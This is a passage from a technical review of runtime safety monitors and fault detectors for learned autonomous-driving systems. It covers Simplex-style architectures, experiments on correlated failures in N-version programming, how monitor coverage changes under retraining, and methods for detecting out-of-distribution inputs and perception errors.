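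The guarantee has practical limits. The detector cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole may fit between the lidar points. The check clears only the rectangle it is given, so the car must still locate its lane. Jackson and colleagues include the stopping distance and the permitted gaps in the certificate, but a real detector would have to get these from a source the main system cannot alter. The lidar experiment also left out the signatures, although signing and checking 100 points took only 1.4 milliseconds in a separate test.

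Lane markings are harder to certify than physical obstacles because they are a social convention. The certificate for them contains a camera image and the proposed lane lines. The detector checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and consistent with markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, it caught several lane errors but failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded.

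Bright reflections on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line too, so Jackson and colleagues added lidar points to check that the lines lie on the ground. The detector correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform, but it relied on the main system's estimate of where the ground was. That estimate came from an algorithm too complex to verify easily, and certified control was meant to avoid relying on such algorithms.

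The approach also requires a main system that can justify its actions. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, may have no intermediate results to put in a certificate. A main system that drives safely but fails to assemble a valid certificate causes a false alarm.

### A verifiable obstacle detector

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the detector its own perception, which uses no machine learning. A conventional lidar program runs alongside the main system's neural networks and looks for obstacles. If it finds one that the networks have missed and the car might hit, the detector brakes. They chose to guard against missed obstacles after reviewing four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the vehicle's software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

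They first reduced the task to what collision avoidance requires. The detector needs to know the distance to an object and the stretch of road that the object blocks. It does not need to know what the object is, or its height unless the car can pass underneath. Overestimates of the distance need a strict limit because they can cause a collision, whereas underestimates may make the car brake needlessly.

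The program, called Depth Clustering, works upwards through each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope between neighbours. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on the upright back of a car. A change of more than 10° marks an obstacle. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the program always detects it. Let α be the slope between the last point on the road and the first point on the obstacle. The slope changes first by α and then by 90° − α, so one of the changes is at least 45°. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the program detects it only if α exceeds 10°.

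The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for detection to be certain. Bansal and colleagues calculated the guaranteed range for an obstacle of a given height and derived a maximum safe speed from it:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the delay before braking and D is the distance available for stopping. For the simulated lidar, with an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar's nominal range was 100 metres. The delay looks optimistic, because the detector's two stages had a measured total time of up to 0.048 seconds, but using that figure lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. Weaker braking has a larger effect. At 4 m/s² on a wet road, the limit would be about 13 m/s.

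The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and ones that are moving away. It requires every beam that hits something solid to return, which may not happen in fog, rain or dust, or on very reflective or transparent surfaces. By one rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. At least one beam also has to reach the road in front of the obstacle, so very close objects need additional sensors. The proof covers the slope test but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise, so a filter could wrongly remove a real obstacle without contradicting the proof.

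Bansal and colleagues checked the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They counted 7,402 as detected by automatic comparison. They inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had split in two, and concluded that the program had missed nothing. If the 7,565 cases were independent, this would support a detection rate of about 99.96% with 95% confidence. But the evidence is weaker than that, because many cases are the same objects in successive frames and the researchers were judging their own program.

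They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car using Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the learned perception system's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start, but above that speed there were more collisions.

Perception Simplex protects only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the neural networks fail to detect it, the detector brakes. Once the networks detect the deer, the detector stops intervening, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be safer than colliding with other traffic, and their detector cannot determine whether that is the case. Catching a planner that wrongly drives into a detected obstacle therefore requires a different detector.

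### Letting learned outputs into the detector

A lidar program with no lane information may brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by letting the fault detector use the outputs of some learned modules, such as lane detection. It excludes modules that feed the learned obstacle detector, because an error in one could mislead both the main system and the fault detector. It also excludes modules that use the obstacle detector's output, because they would create a loop that the paper's analysis does not cover.

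The paper on Synergistic Simplex proves that if learned obstacle detection fails while lane detection works, the car keeps the guarantee of Perception Simplex. If both fail, the car is less safe than with Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error has a 10% chance of causing an accident by itself and a 50% chance of misleading the detector, and an unguarded missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing an accident. When both faults are present, the paper's formulas give an accident risk of 10% with Perception Simplex, 32.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% with no detector.

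Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees safety after a double failure, and that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Both points are fair, but their condition concerns only whether one module feeds the other. Two modules can satisfy it and still use the same camera, so low sun could make both fail. In their main experiment, the lane and obstacle outputs even came from a single end-to-end model. The theorem does not cover how often the two would fail together.

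That experiment used 60 runs in the CARLA simulator, in daylight and without traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With a parked obstacle in the car's lane, the unguarded car crashed in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and the new version stopped safely every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes. Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes because it kept braking to a halt. The new version usually only released the throttle, and it completed seven.

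Synergistic Simplex also lets the detector send its constraints to the planner, which can propose another path before the detector brakes. In a separate simulator, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 routes despite an obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not tested both connections in one vehicle. They also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The results are therefore evidence of fewer unnecessary stops, but they give little information about the added risk when lane detection is wrong.

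### A commercial pairing

NVIDIA says the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines "classical perception with end-to-end AI models". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the company's full driving stack includes Alpamayo, a large model that reasons about driving scenes, along with a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). This sounds like a learned main system with a detector and a more conventional fallback.

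NVIDIA has a clear reason to want such a pairing. When it launched its Halos safety programme in March 2025, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", meaning that engineers cannot verify the parts separately and then combine the results.

NVIDIA states that its DriveOS 6.0 operating system conforms to ASIL D. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process, and TÜV Rheinland assessed its driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. This is useful evidence about the platform and its development, but it does not show what share of the end-to-end model's dangerous errors the classical software catches, and NVIDIA's product description does not give that figure.

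It also does not explain there whether the classical software has its own sensors, or whether it uses neural networks for perception, as "classical" driving software often does. The answers would largely determine which of Bloomfield and Rushby's architectures the design most resembles. If both halves rely on neural networks to find obstacles, Bloomfield and Rushby's analysis would support weak assurance at best.

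According to Constellation Research, Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, described the CLA's system as level 2, which means that a human driver has to supervise it. The driver is therefore another detector and fallback, so even an excellent safety record for the CLA would not show that the two software stacks are safe without a driver.

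## Experiments on checks written by programmers and on monitors of a learning system

Pairing learned software with classical software, as NVIDIA does, is most useful if the two fail on different occasions. Engineers tend to expect this when separate teams build the two components by different methods. Researchers have tested that expectation since the 1980s, first on ordinary programs and later on a simulated car. They have also measured how many real faults a check catches when its author doesn't know the faults in advance.

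### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Each version checks the others, so the method loses much of its value if they fail together. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption statistically. By then, pairs of separately written programs controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

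Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar points, evaluates 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

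Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of these, eight versions failed at once.

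Some individual pairs were much worse than that average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have coincided even once, since the expected number is 0.3. In fact, version 20 failed on every one of the 323 inputs that defeated version 8. An engineer who used version 20 to check version 8 would have had a reference that was wrong every time it was needed. (Two wrong answers can still differ from each other, which would at least reveal a problem.)

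The shared faults were often subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. About half of the 45 faults they found affected two or more programs. The probability models with hard and easy demands predict this pattern.

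### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that it measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted. They considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. In their own study of six versions, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

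Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that their programs were at least as reliable as those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were a condition of entry to the experiment and came after the programmers' own testing. Their best point is that a count of identical faults doesn't measure coincident failures, because faults that look unrelated, in different parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported a test for such failures. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and fixed many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less room to differ.

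A later study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 versions from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and one of their critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger argument about independence. They acknowledge that only a controlled comparison could show whether a stricter process would make coincident failures rarer, and nobody had run one at the time.

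Both sides' results are consistent with redundancy being useful. Voting among three of the 27 versions reduced the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the rate calculated from their individual failure rates would have been about one per million, so a safety case that assumed independence would have understated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

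The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to that problem, so the factor of 40 can't be applied to a car. But one counterexample is enough to show that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

### The same specification given to coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models through five coding tools and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

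Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. Using a different programming language didn't prevent the mistake. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

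Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting still helped. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting works well when one version is poor, but much less well when many versions share a mistake.

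Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed, so the agents were not poor programmers. The result matters for detectors because agents now make it easy to produce a second implementation. A manufacturer could have one model write the planner and another write the program that checks it. It would then need evidence that the two programs don't get the same part of the specification wrong, and using differently named models or different programming languages doesn't provide that evidence.

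### How well programmers choose their checks

A detector usually tests a property of the main system's output instead of computing a second version of the output. Someone has to choose that property before knowing which faults the main system contains.

Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, hired 24 graduate students to write checks for the launch-interceptor problem. Working alone, each student first wrote checks from the specification, then read an existing program and added more. The students differed greatly in how many real errors their checks caught. Some checks tested the right thing but in the wrong place, so they missed the error, and many others reported errors that did not exist.

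Checks written from the specification alone did worse than those checks combined with checks based on the code. This suggests that designers lose some coverage when they derive a detector's check only from a safety requirement to keep it independent of the main system. If the main system is a large neural network, they may have no choice, because there is no readable code to base a check on.

The students' checks also found faults that voting had missed, even with 28 versions and a million inputs. A check inside the program can examine intermediate results, whereas a voter compares only the final ones. Each method found faults that the other missed, so a design that used both would catch more than either alone.

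For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), Van der Meulen drew on a much larger collection of programs, an online programming contest's archive of more than 2.5 million entries written to over 1,500 specifications. He wrote tools that ran the programs, usually on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs per problem, and compared their answers with those of a correct program. He then measured how much a second version or a run-time check reduced the probability of an undetected failure.

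He studied two kinds of check. A plausibility check tests whether an answer is possible, and a self-consistency check tests whether several answers could all be correct. For a program that calculates square roots, for example, a plausibility check could reject negative results, and a self-consistency check could reject a pair of results in which the smaller number has the larger root.

Checks reduced undetected failures, but by much less than a second version of the program did, and far less consistently. Van der Meulen describes it as "fairly random" whether a check matches the faults that programmers make. Part of the reason may be that a few mistakes are very common. In one problem, 8,069 people got their first attempt wrong. Their programs failed on 1,012 different sets of inputs, but only a few of those sets occurred often. Equally sensible checks can therefore look excellent or almost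 useless, depending on whether they happen to catch one of the common mistakes.

Comparing two reliable versions of a program reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. Two unreliable versions failed almost independently, but failures became more strongly correlated as the programs improved, presumably because only the hard mistakes remained.

It is less clear whether checks also lose value as programs become more reliable. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, found that checks helped unreliable programs most. The later thesis reports no correlation between a program's reliability and the benefit of a check. The answer probably depends on the problem and the checks, so a designer whose main system is already fairly good has no general rule for how much a check will help.

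Contest programs are tiny compared with driving software, and most of the programmers were probably students. Some people submitted the same program under two names, but Van der Meulen found that these duplicates were mostly correct, so they should have had little effect on the fault statistics. The study is much better evidence that the benefit of a check varies than of how much benefit to expect from any one check.

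### A controller that learns while its monitor stays the same

All of these experiments used finished programs. A learned driving system changes whenever its developers retrain it, often with data from their own fleet. In the usual argument for a detector, engineers assume that retraining does not affect the detector's coverage. They measure coverage once and then remeasure only the failure rate of each new version of the main system.

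Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage stays the same while the monitored system learns. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. The network steered the car directly from sensor data. A separate monitor, which used no machine learning and was the same at every stage, tracked objects ahead with lidar and triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop safely.

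Each of the five controllers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 trips at four levels of traffic with four random variations of each. The researchers first let the controller drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded drive with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If it could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car and changed the rest of the drive, and the researchers could not have told whether the monitor would have prevented that particular crash.

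C2 and C5 were the two safest controllers when they drove alone. These are their results in default traffic and with twice as many vehicles, as Terrosi and colleagues report them:

| Traffic and controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default, C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles, C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
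| Twice the vehicles, C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but C5 with the monitor crashed 18% more often than C2 with the monitor. The monitor missed 40% of C5's failures, compared with 25% of C2's. This increase by a factor of 1.6 outweighed the reduction in the controller's own failures, which fell only by a factor of about 1.35. C5 with the monitor did worse than C2 with the monitor at all four traffic levels, although the difference in default traffic is small enough to be chance.

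An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and reused that value for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels, but the true rate was 0.174.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the cases in which the controller is about to hit a stopped vehicle, but only 20% of those in which it is about to hit a cyclist crossing from the side. The figures below are invented and count dangerous failures per million kilometres:

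| Controller (invented figures) | Stopped vehicles | Crossing cyclists | Total | Missed by monitor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 100 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 83% |
| Retrained, version A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 67% |
| Retrained, version B | 20 | 25 | 45 | 2 + 20 = 22 | 51% |

The monitor performs equally well on each task in all three rows. In version A, the controller has learned to avoid stopped vehicles, but the monitor already caught most errors of that kind. Coverage falls because errors that are harder to catch make up a larger share of those that remain, but the car is still safer than before. In version B, the controller has also become worse with cyclists. It makes fewer than half as many dangerous errors as the original controller, but the complete car has more accidents.

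A fall in coverage does not by itself mean that the car has become less safe. If the monitor still detects failures equally well in each kind of situation, the car can become less safe only if some kind of dangerous failure becomes more common. Retraining can easily cause this, because a network that improves on average may get worse at something rare. The monitor's ability to detect failures can also change. For instance, if the new controller drives faster, the monitor has less time to react to the same obstacle.

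The false alarm rate also depended on the controller. In the two levels with more vehicles, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% of time steps with C1 and 0.8% with C5, with ten steps per second. On a real road, braking for these alarms would have made the car unusable and might have caused rear-end collisions. The experiment did not include such collisions because the monitor could brake only when a crash was already coming.

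Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size. Without the monitor, even their best controller crashed about once every three and a half kilometres in default traffic, and the monitor was crude. The five controllers came from a single course of training, so the experiment can't show how often a later version makes the complete car less safe. Between C1 and C5, the complete car improved at every level of traffic, even though the monitor's coverage fell.

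### Measuring again after each change

Developers therefore have to measure coverage again after each retraining, using failures that the new controller produces. This takes a lot of work, because each measurement needs thousands of new failures. Failures saved from the previous version are a poor substitute, because they contain the old mixture of easy and hard cases.

Developers could avoid some of this work by measuring coverage separately for each kind of situation. In the invented example, if they knew the 90% and 20% figures, they would only need to count how often the new controller gets into each kind of trouble. This works if the categories are fine enough that retraining doesn't change the mix of situations within each one, which is hard to establish for situations nobody has thought of.

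*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests a safety filter that assumes a certain vehicle mass and braking force. When the researchers changed these properties of the vehicle without updating the filter, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes and heavy loads. Updating the filter eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes it then had to intervene more often.

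*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that detection errors, response delays and whether recovery is still possible should be checked together after a change to the learned controller, the monitor or the backup. It also warns against raising the alarm threshold just to reduce interventions, since this can hide a decline in safety. A team that sees more false alarms after retraining would have a reason to raise the threshold.

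Retraining matters much less for a detector with a proof that covers every command. It may change the mix of failures, but that can't lower the detector's coverage of the failures the proof rules out. If the detector gets obstacle positions from the retrained network, however, the developers also have to test those positions again.

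## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar situations and perception errors

A detector that takes obstacle positions from a neural network needs a way to recognise when the network is wrong. Nobody can write an exact rule for this, so most monitors check for indirect signs, such as an image unlike the training images or high uncertainty in the network's output. Researchers have tested many of these monitors, mostly on recorded images and in simulators. Their results are hard to compare, partly because they were not all trying to detect the same thing.

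### Four problems that look alike

A car can leave its ODD, receive an image unlike its training data, meet a requirements gap, or simply make a perception error. A snowstorm may cause all four at once, but each can also occur alone:

- A car approved only for Germany crosses into Austria on a clear day. The road looks like the ones in its training data, the network identifies everything correctly, and the requirements still give the right behaviour. The car is outside its ODD and nothing else is wrong.
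- A network trained on summer images receives an image of a pedestrian in a heavy winter coat, in conditions that the ODD allows. It detects the pedestrian anyway, and the car gives way as required. The image is unlike the training data, but there is no error.
- The car reaches the flooded dip described earlier, on a permitted road. Its network, trained on many flooded roads, correctly labels the water, but no requirement forbids driving into it. This is purely a requirements gap.
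- At noon on a dry street, the network misses a pedestrian who looks like thousands of others in its training data. This is purely a perception error.

Of the four cases, a location check would catch only the border crossing. A detector of unfamiliar images might stop the car for the winter coat but would not stop it from hitting the pedestrian at noon. Even a perfect detector of perception errors would not stop the car from driving into the water, because the network made no error there.

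Unfamiliar situations and perception errors can also overlap. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a vehicle whose network has no label for dogs. The dog is unfamiliar, and the network cannot label it correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes a traffic sign that is too rare in the training data from one that the network failed to learn because of how its developers trained it. More data might fix the first problem but not the second.

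An input is *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the network's errors, because unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. They brightened a set of test images in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No particular step made the images unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard four correct answers for every error it caught.

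### How the methods work

The simplest method compares measured conditions with the written ODD. A car might check that its position is inside the approved map area, its speed is below 60 km/h and its rain sensor reads below a set limit, and raise an alarm if any check fails. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds such a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Among other things, the monitor checks that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and is rolled no more than 10° to either side.

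Engineers can verify rules like these by ordinary means, but the rules cover only what the system measures. The ODD for the runway detector also required clear daylight and no fog. The data did not include the weather, so the monitor could not check it.

Most other methods produce a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One common score is the largest softmax value of a classification network. The network gives each label a raw value z, and the softmax function divides each e^z by the sum of all of them, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw values are 4 for a car, 1 for a truck and 0 for a bicycle, the largest softmax value is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.94. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest is 0.40. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first answer and reject the second.

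This score measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained only to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Conversely, a familiar object, such as a distant vehicle half hidden by a hedge, can be ambiguous.

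Other monitors use the network's *features*, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the average for each class, allowing for how much they normally vary:

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

Here e lists the new input's features, μ is the class average and Σ describes the normal variation. For uncorrelated features, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them. Suppose one feature differs from the average by 1 and has a standard deviation of 1, while another differs by 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d² = 1² + 5² = 26, and nearly all of it comes from the second feature, although its difference is smaller. The monitor uses the distance to the nearest class.

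Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features works only if those features capture what is unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs. They measured the result by *AUROC*, the probability that a random abnormal input gets a higher alarm score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.537, because the training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. With larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a developer who doesn't know what the car will encounter can't choose them in advance.

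*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check on features, which is to identify the meaningful features the network's answer depends on and then reject an answer if those features are absent. This could catch a confident answer about an image that looks normal but produces none of the features the network should be using.

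A monitor can also use *reconstruction error*, the difference between an image and an autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its training images and rebuild them accurately, so a new image that it rebuilds badly is probably unfamiliar. If four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 are rebuilt as 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is (0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.005. But an autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar object well if the object is made of familiar edges and textures, and a small obstacle adds little to an error averaged over the whole image.

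Disagreement between networks is another sign of error. If three networks estimate the distance to an object as 19, 20 and 21 metres, the standard deviation is 0.8 metres. If they estimate 12, 20 and 35 metres, it is 9.5 metres, and at least two of them must be badly wrong. The same method works with different sensors. But if all three networks miss a pedestrian, they agree, and the method does not detect the error. Separately written programs have failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to expect networks to share errors more often than they would if they failed independently.

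Checking for consistency over time requires only one network. If the network detects a cyclist in nine frames and not in the tenth, the tenth result is probably wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree. Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, a large network that takes both images and text, to assess from video whether the robot's task is progressing. The second check is useful because a stalled robot's plans may be entirely consistent. Developers can build Sentinel from successful runs alone.

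### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Developers often choose a threshold by trial and error. *Conformal prediction* sets one that guarantees an average miss rate, as long as certain assumptions hold. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use it for a monitor that judges whether a planned path will cause a collision. The basic calculation has four steps:

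1. Collect n paths that are known to be unsafe and that nobody used to train the monitor.
2. Give each path the score 1 − p, where p is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the path is unsafe.
3. To miss at most a share α of unsafe paths, sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm for any new path whose score is at or below the threshold.

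With 99 unsafe paths and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the monitor raises an alarm whenever p is at least 0.15. The method works because a new unsafe path is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The monitor's estimates don't have to be accurate, but poor estimates will cause many false alarms.

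The guarantee requires the new unsafe paths to be *exchangeable* with the collected ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mixture of situations. A new kind of hazard breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a monitor that misses every crossing cyclist can still satisfy it if cyclists make up no more than a tenth of the cases and the monitor catches the rest. The guarantee sets no limit on false alarms.

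Very low miss rates also need a lot of data. Position (n + 1)(1 − α) exists in the list only if n is at least 1/α − 1, so the 99.999% coverage in the earlier example needs at least 99,999 unsafe paths. With fewer paths, the method sets an infinite threshold and the monitor raises an alarm every time.

Robotics researchers use conformal thresholds that change during a task, because a score that is normal at the end may be abnormal at the start. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a robot monitor with deliberately altered examples to make it more robust when conditions change after deployment.

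### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

A learned detector must distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones after training only on familiar examples, because the unfamiliar ones appear after deployment. Theorists have studied when more training data will bring such a detector as close as desired to the best possible performance.

A learned detector cannot become perfect if the same image could be either familiar or unfamiliar. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. For ordinary fully connected networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but the number is so large that this helps little in practice. They conclude that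 nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a detector can learn to reject unfamiliar inputs if each one is more than some known distance τ from every familiar input. The detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as the training data grow, it accepts nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, one fixed number of training examples is enough for every case. Without that limit, the detector still succeeds eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

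A sufficiently smooth probability distribution can replace the minimum distance. But if we know only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples, and no algorithm can reliably find the right one.

On the road, there is often no clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Fog thickens gradually, and a pedestrian can be partly hidden by any amount. The theorems imply that a detector's success on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. However, they concern the worst case, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch perception errors in familiar conditions, such as failing to see a pedestrian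 at noon.

### Measuring what a monitor changes

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of a monitor's effect on the whole system. *Safety gain* is the hazard the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful operation the monitor prevents. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures for driving perception.

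When a monitor accepts or rejects single images, the measures are simple counts. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images and found that it was wrong on 20.2% of them. This error rate is high partly because the test was strict and required the predicted box to match the true runway closely.

They added three monitors. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The image monitor rejected pictures with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The feature monitor drew boxes around the internal values that accompanied correct detections and rejected anything outside them. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

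| Monitor | Errors rejected (safety gain) | Errors accepted (residual hazard) | Correct outputs rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Feature | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The three monitors catch mostly different errors, so their combined total is nearly the sum of their individual totals. Together they catch 97 errors by rejecting 408 images, but rejecting 408 images at random would catch about 82. The error rate among the images they accept is still 17.7%. The feature monitor is the most selective of the three, catching 40 errors with 106 rejections, while rejecting as many images at random would catch about 21.

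Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images with blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, at three levels of severity. In five of the 15 conditions, the image monitor rejected every image. This removed all the errors, but under medium defocus blur it also removed the 58% of answers that were correct. Dario and colleagues consider this loss acceptable if such conditions are rare, but conclude that the monitors as a whole reject too much to be used in a safety-critical system.

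### Why a good detection score may not prevent accidents

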